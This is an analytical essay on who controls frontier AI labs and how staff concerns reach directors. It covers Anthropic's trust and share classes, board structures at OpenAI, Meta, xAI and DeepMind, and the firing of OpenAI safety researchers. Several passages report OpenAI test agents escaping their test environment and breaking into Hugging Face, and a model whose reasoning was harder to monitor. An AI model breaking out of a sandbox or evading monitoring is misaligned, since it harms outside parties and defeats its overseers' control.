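Anthropic's Class F share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the group for 90 days. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that each founder can name successors in a ranked, confidential list. Shareholders may therefore not know whose judgment they will depend on next. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that once the share lapses, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms slow any attempt to replace a whole board, which would protect directors who had just dismissed a popular chief executive.

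In the prospectus, Anthropic calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and gives this as a reason for them to have votes. The claim is also a fairly clear statement of key-person risk, because a director who believes it will hesitate to decide that someone else should run the company.

### Who can overrule the trust

Because the trust can remove the directors it elects, a chief executive facing dismissal could ask the trustees to intervene, and they might well do so if the news surprised them. Under the original design, the trustees receive advance notice of certain key board actions, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). If dismissing the chief executive is one of those actions, directors could not keep the plan from the trustees the way OpenAI's directors kept theirs from Microsoft.

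There were four trustees and one empty seat when Anthropic filed. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October. So half of the trustees had dealt with Anthropic's leaders in that role for less than six months. Trustees don't need expertise in machine learning to judge a chief executive's candour, but they do need some experience of the person.

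The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they choose their own successors by majority vote, for renewable terms of one year. They must notify the board's nominating committee beforehand. Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee, which Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve for independent directors. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company." She will know in advance who the new trustees are, but the notice gives her no veto over them. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders had helped to select the first trustees, and called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

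Trustees can't give the chief executive instructions either. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They advise and choose directors.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the trust only with the employees' help. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the trust to take over only once enough founders have left.

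Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could terminate the trust, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Loops found no such provision in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Moving this power from investors to founders and staff makes the trust safer from shareholders who want faster profits. But it may weaken the trust in a dispute about the chief executive, because his fellow founders and employees are the most likely to take his side.

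OpenAI's staff had no votes in 2023 and could only threaten to leave. If Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, Anthropic's staff could join the founders in overruling the trust that elects most of the company's board. This doesn't make a revolt likely. Employees might side with the trust if the directors gave them good evidence, and the founders could not overrule it without their votes. Still, a director who wanted to remove Amodei would be wise to consider how employees might vote, as well as the board.

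Financial incentives would also differ from those at OpenAI. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth around $21 billion at the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026, although each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If the share price fell sharply after a dismissal, employees with shares would see at once how much they had lost. But they could also sell on the public market, so their savings would no longer depend on one private sale that the chief executive's departure might cancel.

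Anthropic's large partners have money at stake but almost no votes. Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, both in Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, and its job offer mattered more than a vote would have. Google still has up to $10 billion of further financing to provide to Anthropic, subject to conditions, and contracts with several suppliers govern when Anthropic can draw money. Zinner rightly warns that the existence of such rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to apply pressure. Directors planning a dismissal would still want to know how each partner would immediately respond.

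### OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

Altman still has no block of votes to protect him. Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its investors' profits. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. On paper, the foundation's board could replace those directors with others, who could then replace Altman.

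Many people sit on both boards, however, so the foundation offers little independent judgment. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has made two partial exceptions. Kolter serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

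Kolter chairs the board-level Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the safety of OpenAI's models. Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power may be more useful than the power to dismiss Altman, because directors can stop a dangerous release without asking staff to choose between the board and their chief executive. However, it does not address a chief executive's lack of candour.

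These arrangements depend on an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A critic told Fortune in June 2026 that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. The critic added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

Meta's board could dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then remove every director at the next shareholder vote, whatever the staff thought of him. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, and in 2025 they gave him about 61% of the total vote, though he owned around an eighth of the company. He also chairs the board. The directors can advise him or resign in public, but anyone who complains to them about Zuckerberg is relying on people he can remove.

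xAI, Musk's AI company, became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Musk runs SpaceX and controls most of its votes, so an xAI employee with a complaint about him is in much the same position as one at Meta. Musk's lawyers spent the spring of 2026 arguing in court that OpenAI's directors had been unable to hold Altman to account. Directors at Musk's own company would find it harder still to do that to him.

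Google DeepMind differs from the other four because it is a division of Google, which belongs to Alphabet. Alphabet's management can replace DeepMind's head without a shareholder vote or a meeting of independent directors. DeepMind sought a more independent legal structure for years, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have voting control of Alphabet, with slightly more than half of the votes between them.

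Whoever runs DeepMind could still be hard to replace, because researchers might follow a leader they admired to a rival, and rivals would pay them well. But Alphabet has other businesses and other AI researchers, so it could survive losses that would have destroyed OpenAI in 2023. Staff who distrust the head of DeepMind can also complain to more senior executives, whose jobs don't depend on that person. If they distrust Alphabet's chief executive, they need the board to act, and it can't do so without the support of Page and Brin.

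## Resignations, petitions and letters from staff

Murati and Sutskever could tell OpenAI's independent directors what they knew because the directors wanted to hear it. Most employees who distrust their leaders are not asked what they know, and many have never met a director. They can resign, or stay and complain, alone or with colleagues.

### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two options for people who think an organisation is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from inside, which he called voice. Leaving is simple, but managers may learn from it only that someone was unhappy. An employee who speaks up can explain the problem, but needs someone to listen and may annoy the people who decide on promotions.

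Managers pay more attention to critics who could easily leave. AI researchers usually can, and Fortune (2023) noted the strong demand for them when OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. But critics lose this influence once they leave. Hirschman argued that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to go, which leaves it with fewer critics just when it needs them. Loyalty slows this loss because it makes people stay and complain for longer.

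If the most worried members of a lab's safety staff resign, those who remain will be less worried on average. A director who asks staff about their concerns a year later may hear fewer complaints, even if nothing has improved.

A staff complaint can also fail because it stops with management. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to a letter that twenty House Democrats sent Altman on 29 October. According to the letter, the executives answered that slowing the tests would delay the models' release. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers took this account from The New York Times and complained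 that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter. If the account is right, the employees told the people who would normally handle such a concern, but the warning never reached a director, who could have asked what monitoring there was.

### Three departures

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. Several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, left around the same time, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. In Albert Hirschman's terms, this is a preference for exit over voice.

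At least some of the board probably knew of the dispute before the departure, since Sutskever, then a director, later testified about Amodei's demands. But Altman and Brockman were also directors, and Sutskever's testimony doesn't show whether Amodei took his case to an independent director. OpenAI kept its leaders and lost some of the researchers most concerned about safety. The departure changed the industry far more than it changed OpenAI, because it created a strong competitor with a different kind of board.

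When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported. He did not say whether he had gone to a director first. Doing so would have been easier a year earlier, when Sutskever, who co-led his team, still sat on the board.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who also left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that his concerns began before Altman's dismissal, but that the removal of three safety-focused directors had more or less settled the matter. He suspected that many colleagues who resigned shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to artificial general intelligence and not ready for it. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. His account suggests one way a change of directors can cause resignations, because staff who think no director is likely to listen have less reason to stay and argue.

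After Leike left, OpenAI broke up the team he had led. On 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after he publicly explained why he left, the board announced a new Safety and Security Committee. The timing suggests his criticism had some effect, but OpenAI was also starting to train a new flagship model and may have planned the committee anyway. Altman was one of its first members, so a complaint about him would have gone to a committee he sat on.

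People leave for many reasons, so directors cannot rely on a count of resignations. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI lost Altman's top deputy, its chief operating officer and its chief revenue officer within a month. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed the changes mainly to strategy before a planned share listing. According to the radio station KFGO, one researcher who resigned in February 2026 over ChatGPT's advertising, which she thought could manipulate users, wrote an essay about it for The New York Times. When people don't explain why they are leaving, directors who want to know have to ask them, ideally before they go.

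Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than Leike's. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and he wrote on X that AI labs were "gambling with our lives." His main worry was AI systems that could improve themselves automatically (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

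According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the posts reached over 100 million views within days and united Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block dangerous models. The article also argues that Congress took notice because Hubinger, a senior colleague, had backed Coxon within hours. That is plausible, but the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed lawmakers that summer, so Coxon does not deserve all the credit.

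Published accounts do not mention any approach to Anthropic's directors or to the trustees who elect most of them. This fits his complaint, which was that the whole industry was taking a reckless risk, not that Dario Amodei had misled anyone. Anthropic's board could have slowed Anthropic down, but replacing Amodei would not have stopped the other labs.

Still, a public resignation can force a board to take up a subject. The investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk Coxon described had better appear in its prospectus. Directors sign a prospectus and can be liable for leaving out something important, so they would at least have had to consider whether to include the risk.

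Hubinger's response may be the more useful example for staff who want to stay. He spoke as plainly as Coxon had, without resigning. But his statement was about the dangers of AI in general, and Anthropic's leaders often say similar things. An employee who accused the chief executive of lying would take a much greater risk.

### The petition and the safety of numbers

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter called for slowing development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The signers included 394 people at OpenAI. Jasmine Wang, who worked on OpenAI's safety team, had coined the term "pacing".

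Nothing published about the petition suggests that its organisers approached directors first. It was a request to the whole industry, which no single board could grant. OpenAI took several steps in the following months. On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators greater access to the company. By late October OpenAI had paused the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according to the House Democrats' letter. The petition may have contributed to these steps, but so may the break-in, Coxon's resignation and pressure from Congress.

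Staff had a reason to sign together, because each signatory's risk of dismissal falls as more people sign. Suppose management would dismiss three signatories, chosen at random, as a warning to the rest. Each signatory's chance of losing their job would be 30% if ten people signed and about 0.8% if 394 did. Management could also dismiss all ten signatories of the shorter list and carry on, but dismissing 394 people would halt much of the company's work.

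A complaint signed by many employees is harder to dismiss as a personal grudge. But the number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks, because people often sign after seeing their friends' names.

The first few people to sign a staff petition or letter take most of the risk. Someone who would happily be the hundredth name may refuse to be the first, and if everyone thinks this way, nobody signs, even if most of the staff agree. An organiser can avoid this by collecting names privately and publishing them only when there are enough, but people have to trust the organiser with their names, and the organiser is still at risk.

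The arithmetic also understates the risk to people who stand out, because managers who want to punish someone are more likely to choose whoever wrote the text or argued for it in public. OpenAI dismissed Wang that autumn, for what it says were unrelated reasons.

### How staff changed Greg Brockman's mind

In 2026, Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates favourable to the AI industry, after employees objected. He and his wife, Anna, had given the fund $25 million in 2025, and the fund had said they would give the same amount in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times, reports that employees criticised the donations as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. Brockman said he was giving in a personal capacity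 and did not agree with all of the fund's spending.

On 1 June, Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed staff a draft blog post about the company's political views, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). In the published post, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time."

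Lovely, drawing on internal Slack messages, credits the employees with the reversal. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival fund to which OpenAI employees pledged more than $200,000 in July, attributed it to pressure from both inside and outside the company. The second donation was already late by then, since Leading the Future had expected it in the first quarter, so Brockman may have had doubts of his own. He also did not rule out giving later. Leading the Future had another $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so it could continue without Brockman's money.

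The published accounts do not mention any role for the board, and the employees did not need its help. Brockman could cancel the donation himself with almost nothing to lose, whereas a long quarrel would have taken up staff time and perhaps led to resignations. Everybody agreed on what he had done, so the employees did not have to prove misconduct. They only had to persuade him that the donation was unwise.

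Petitions and mass protest are best suited to decisions that everyone can see, such as a donation reported in a newspaper, which hundreds of people can object to. They work much less well against a chief executive who misleads directors. Few employees can know what the chief executive told the board, and those who do would identify themselves by describing it on Slack, so complaints about candour usually need a director's involvement. For example, perhaps only two people knew what Altman and Kwon had each told Murati about a model's safety review.

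A crowd can also be wrong. The employees who demanded Altman's return in November 2023 had the numbers too, but little of the evidence.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in autumn 2026. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's later reporting, dates the dismissals to the same day. Korbak and Balesni studied how to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can spot bad intentions in it. Both also helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the investigation's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI behaviour. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that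 a system is safe enough to use.

The inquiry reportedly began after The Information published an article on 1 September about Astra, a new OpenAI model. According to the article, Astra used a technique that made its reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. That month, its security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The security staff found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. OpenAI already had reason to worry about security because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

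OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). A spokesperson later alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. The company did not say what information the researchers had shared or which policies they had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

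Each of the three answered publicly on 8 October. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he communicated with METR. He said that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he said he had never done. He called the stated reason a pretext and invited OpenAI to send him any specific concerns in writing. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

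Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove her access when she asked. She said she later opened a sensitive message by mistake because her mail program mixed the executive's inbox with her own, and that she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (Welborn, 2026, *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot*). In an internal memo two days earlier, an unnamed research leader had praised the three researchers' work and denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns.

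### Board members, a rumoured memo and the letter

The letter OpenAI mentioned was Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that Balesni had been working with other companies on shared commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (the company's top executives). They add that he understood senior people at OpenAI to support this work. They do not claim that any director had approved what he shared with outsiders, although some press summaries suggested that directors had supported him.

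He was discussing a project with directors, and nothing in the letter suggests that he had complained to them about Altman, so this contact was probably not escalation either. Those directors would still know what he told them about his outside contacts and whether anyone objected. OpenAI has not said whether its investigators spoke to them.

The letter also mentions a rumour inside OpenAI about "a shared board-level memo". The three wrote that nobody had raised this with them, so they had been unable to respond to what they believed was a mistaken assumption. They did not describe the memo or the accusation. The rumour could have been that someone leaked a confidential board document to an outsider, or that someone sent the board a memo of their own. The second would have been an ordinary informal way to reach the directors, and punishing it would be much harder to defend. OpenAI has released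 no information that shows which it was, or whether such a memo had anything to do with the dismissals.

Korbak and his colleagues addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, all of which they said had oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI. Only the Safety and Security Committee is clearly a committee of directors. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI staff who advise management on the risks of the company's models. The letter refers to "every person on this email thread", so they evidently emailed it to the recipients as well as publishing it.

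The dismissed employees asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, and a public commitment that staff could raise concerns. They did not ask for their jobs back, or for the directors to investigate the dismissals. They said they were worried about their former colleagues, whom they described as now afraid to speak.

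Management agreed with the recommendations, according to the internal memo. But none of OpenAI's directors appears to have answered the letter publicly by early December 2026. They may have replied privately, or asked for the investigation's findings without announcing it. Boards usually leave the dismissal of individual employees to management, and directors may also have kept quiet in case of a lawsuit. But if the remaining staff never hear about a private inquiry, they can't tell that it happened.

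House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman to ask what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss anyone for sharing safety information. Constantin reported that they set a deadline of 13 November. They addressed the letter to the chief executive, although the dispute was about how his own company had treated its critics.

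### Retaliation or enforcement of confidentiality

A company can have a genuine rule and still enforce it mainly against people it dislikes. If a dismissed employee had broken a rule and also criticised the company, neither fact shows whether the dismissal was retaliation. That depends on whether the company would have dismissed the same person for the same conduct if they had never raised a concern. Directors cannot observe this directly, but they can look at the timing of the dismissal, how the company treated similar cases, whether the employee could have known about the rule, and what reasons the company gave. These questions are useful whatever the law says, though laws against retaliation add their own requirements.

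A dismissal that closely follows a complaint looks suspicious, but here the timing fits both retaliation and a leak inquiry. METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in in late August, and all three researchers posted on X in September about safety or about slowing AI development, so they had been prominent critics for weeks. But the article about Astra appeared on 1 September, and a company looking for a leak would also have begun its inquiry that month. Directors could learn more from the inquiry's records. If investigators started with everyone who knew about Astra's design and narrowed the list, they were probably looking for a leak. If they started with the three researchers, they would need to explain why they singled them out.

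Equal treatment is harder to judge, because outsiders hear about only some dismissals. The best-known earlier case also involved safety. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that in 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher and ally of Sutskever, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner disputed the leaking allegation and said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. A safety executive also lost her job around the start of 2026 after opposing erotic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Her case is weak evidence of how OpenAI enforces confidentiality, but it is relevant to how the company treats critics.

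The dismissals of safety researchers could be a pattern of retaliation, or they could follow from the work that safety staff do. Suppose safety staff make up 5% of a company's employees but have half of its conversations with outside researchers. If the company enforced a rule about such conversations evenly, safety staff would still account for about half of the dismissals, ten times their share of the workforce. The number of safety researchers dismissed is therefore weak evidence of retaliation. Better evidence would be how the company treated an engineer or salesperson who shared similarly sensitive material but had never criticised the company. Directors could also ask whether security staff demanded to see the phones of people outside the safety teams.

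The 394 signatures on the petition also don't show whether OpenAI wanted to frighten its critics. The company evidently did not dismiss everyone who signed, but it could have frightened them without dismissing them all.

The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says the researchers broke "clear policies". The researchers say the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along. Both could be right about different rules. An employee doesn't need to be warned not to pass model designs to an outsider, but may not know how much to tell an evaluator the company has invited in. Everyone also knows not to read an executive's private email, so in Wang's case the question is whether she opened it by accident. Her requests to IT and her message to the executive should still exist, and would largely settle that question.

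The disappearing messages are weak evidence on their own. Sutskever used disappearing email for his memo, and people turn the setting on for ordinary privacy. They would matter much more if OpenAI had told staff to keep their messages with evaluators, because the three would then have broken a known rule and destroyed the best evidence of what they had said.

OpenAI's public reasons have consistently concerned the mishandling of sensitive information, but they are too vague for anyone to check. They also fit poorly with Korbak's account. He says that OpenAI told him in person that the problem was his communication with METR, whereas the company told Fortune that the three had broken information policies and did not link the dismissals to METR. OpenAI may have had several reasons and told him only one. It may also have legal or privacy reasons for keeping the details from the public, but these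 would not normally prevent it from giving each employee a written explanation.

The directors on the Safety and Security Committee could read the evidence without publishing it. They could ask what the breach "beyond" the letter was, and then ask the three researchers to respond. Any director who had discussed Balesni's work with him would have to leave the judgment to others and give evidence instead.

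## How often concerns about a chief executive reach directors

There are three publicly documented cases of staff at a frontier AI lab taking a complaint about a top executive to a director, and a fourth that is doubtful. All four are from OpenAI.

| Who complained, and about whom | When | Route | Outcome | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, about Altman | Autumn 2023 | Private talks with the independent directors, then a memo | The board dismissed Altman, who returned within a week | Press reports after the dismissal, then testimony in Musk's lawsuit |
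| Murati, about Altman | Autumn 2023 | Talks with directors, and screenshots that Sutskever passed on | The same | A New York Times article in 2024, then testimony |
| Sutskever, about Brockman | 2023 | A second memo | The board took away Brockman's seat but let him keep his job; nobody outside knows what part the memo played | Sutskever's deposition in 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, about Brockman (doubtful) | By the end of 2020 | Unclear; Sutskever, then a director, knew of the demand | Brockman stayed and Amodei left | Sutskever's deposition in 2025 |

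Amodei's case is doubtful because Sutskever, a director, was also his colleague and may have heard about the demand through ordinary work.

The three clear cases are better counted as one when judging how often concerns reach directors, because all three complaints came from a single crisis at a single company. Sutskever and Murati complained in the same few months, Sutskever's memo about Altman used Murati's screenshots, and the board acted against Altman and Brockman on the same day.

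Some better-known episodes don't belong on the list of concerns about Altman that were brought to directors. Zilis objected to the way OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but she was a director herself. The employees who warned that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly reached only executives. Balesni talked to directors about a project, not about Altman. The list may be incomplete even for 2023, because McCauley testified that senior leaders had raised worries, and she may have meant more people than Murati and Sutskever.

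No such complaint has become public at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

### Why the list gives no rate

Calculating a rate from the list would require knowing how many complaints reached directors but never became public. Four public cases are equally consistent with 8 complaints to directors, half of which became public, and 40 complaints, a tenth of which did.

Even a complete list of complaints to directors would not show what share of concerns reach them, because that also depends on how many concerns staff had. For example, 40 complaints would mean that half of concerns reached a director if senior staff at the labs had 80 serious concerns about their chief executives over these years, but only one in ten if they had 400.

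Between the start of 2022 and early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI built AI models for a combined total of about 23 company-years (xAI only started in 2023). One public dispute in that time is a rate of about 4% per company per year, but a single event could easily be luck. The usual 95% confidence interval, which assumes that disputes occur independently and at a constant rate, runs from about 0.1% to 24% a year.

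Even that wide interval is too generous, because the OpenAI dispute prompted the count. A researcher who picked five technology companies in 2022, without knowing what would happen, might well have found no disputes.

### Why the record is mostly about OpenAI

Much of the list comes from Musk's lawsuit. Without it, the complaint about Brockman and Amodei's demand would probably still be private, and the complaints about Altman would rest on journalists' anonymous sources and a few interviews. No comparable lawsuit has made another frontier lab's directors and former executives testify under oath about their chief executive.

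Departures also helped make the complaints public. Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all left OpenAI before they testified. Directors who are still on a board, and executives who still work for the person they complained about, are much less likely to describe the complaint in public.

The outcome of a complaint also affects whether the public learns of it. OpenAI could not hide the dismissal of a famous chief executive, and journalists wanted to know who had complained. If the directors had privately told Altman to keep them better informed, and he had done so, Sutskever's memo might never have come out. The complaints most often missing from the public record are therefore probably those that a board handles quietly and well.

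Suppose directors at OpenAI and at another lab each received five complaints. Suppose also that lawsuits and departures gave each OpenAI complaint a 60% chance of becoming public, while each complaint at the other lab had a 5% chance. OpenAI would then have three public cases on average, and the other lab would have a 77% chance of having none (0.95⁵). An observer who initially thought the other lab was equally likely to have received five complaints or none, and who then found no public cases, should lower the probability of five only from 50% to about 44%. These percentages are invented, but they show why Anthropic's lack of public cases is only weak evidence that its directors have heard no complaints.

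Labs also disclose some trouble only when outsiders make them. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) wrote that OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it. All three help AI whistleblowers and are critics of OpenAI. Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in, but when a chief executive misleads a board, there is usually no outside victim to announce it.

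### What ordinary employees report, and to whom

The labs provide few cases, so the next best evidence is about companies in general. In 2023 the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US organisation that has surveyed employees about workplace conduct since 1994, asked 2,845 people at American for-profit companies whether they had seen misconduct and what they did about it. According to ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), 46% had observed misconduct. Of those, 64% had reported it, down from 75% in 2017. Of the people who reported it, 49% felt they had suffered retaliation.

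The worldwide figures are higher. ECI's *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) covers 75,495 employees in 42 countries. In the median country, 65% of employees observed misconduct, and 72% of those reported it. Corporate Compliance Insights (2025) says that Ethisphere, a company that assesses corporate ethics programmes, found that only half of employees who witness misconduct report it. The best available estimates of the reporting rate therefore range from 50% to 72%.

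All these surveys measure whether an employee told anyone about any kind of misconduct, from bullying to bribery, and they rely on respondents' own judgment of what they saw. Respondents could hardly ever have observed whether a chief executive was candid with the board, since most employees don't know what directors are told. The surveys probably overstate how readily people would complain about a chief executive, because telling a supervisor about a colleague's expenses is much easier than telling a director about the person who runs the company. They could also understate it in one respect, because a chief scientist, unlike a warehouse worker, may have a director's telephone number.

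ECI's figures for particular kinds of misconduct are more relevant to the complaints at OpenAI. Between 2017 and 2023, the rate at which US witnesses reported misconduct fell by 35% for lying to employees, 35% for falsifying financial information and 32% for conflicts of interest. If people have become more reluctant to report dishonesty, complaints about dishonest chief executives have probably become rarer too, even if the dishonesty itself has not.

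Employees who report misconduct usually tell someone close to them at work. *Reporting of Observed Misconduct* (2022), a one-page brief from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' Office of Internal Audit and Ethics, gives ECI's figures from November 2021. Of those who reported, 44% told a supervisor, 27% another manager, 25% an ethics or compliance department and 24% human resources. The figures add up to more than 100% because some people told more than one recipient. The brief has no figure for directors.

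Hotlines receive very little. Ethics Resource Center (2010), ECI's predecessor, found that only three in every 100 reports of misconduct went to one. Take 1,000 American employees and apply these rates in turn, although the hotline figure is much older than the others:

- 460 see misconduct
- about 294 of them report it
- about 9 of those use a hotline

A board whose audit committee reads every hotline report would see about 2% of what the employees saw. The other reports might reach directors, but only if a manager passed them on.

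Ordinary reports are also usually quick. In ECI's 2021 figures, 70% of those who reported did so within a week, and another 15% within a month. But Sutskever thought about Altman's removal for at least a year. An annual survey might have recorded him in 2022 as a witness who had told nobody, and in 2023 as one who had gone to the board.

Few people take misconduct straight to outsiders. In a 2011 survey of more than 4,000 employees, one in six of those who reported misconduct had ever gone to a regulator or another outside body, and 84% of these had tried their company's own procedures first, according to Davis Polk's *Survey Shows Employees Use Internal Channels for Reporting Misconduct*. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to the labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, adds that three-quarters of whistleblowers who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission had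 first tried to raise the matter internally. Award recipients are an unusual group because their tips led to successful cases, but both figures suggest that when a complaint about a lab becomes public, someone inside, though not necessarily a director, has usually heard it before.

### Two million reports, and none from OpenAI's memo

The largest body of evidence about internal complaints comes from companies that run reporting systems for other firms. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses one provider's records of nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. The records show how much detail each report contained, how long management took to review it and what the outcome was.

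Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, according to *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, from the anti-corruption research centre U4. Their 2018 article for a general audience, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, explained that a high number of reports need not mean that a company has more problems. It may mean that management is trying to find them early.

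This is a correlation, and well-run companies may have both heavily used reporting systems and few lawsuits. Even so, OpenAI's four public cases and Anthropic's none don't show that OpenAI's staff have more to complain about. They also don't show that OpenAI has a healthy reporting system, because its cases became public through a crisis and a lawsuit.

Records like these are bound to undercount complaints about chief executives because they include only what somebody enters into the system. They would not have included Sutskever's telephone call to Toner, his disappearing email or Murati's talks with directors. They are much better at capturing a junior employee's complaint about a manager.

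Investigators cannot confirm many of the complaints that companies receive. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026) divides the reports handled by its customers into 24 kinds of risk. The companies confirmed more than half of the reports they investigated in only nine of these. If complaints about chief executives are similar, even a complete count of the complaints that reached directors would be much higher than the number of chief executives who had done what they were accused of.

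### Fraud by owners and executives

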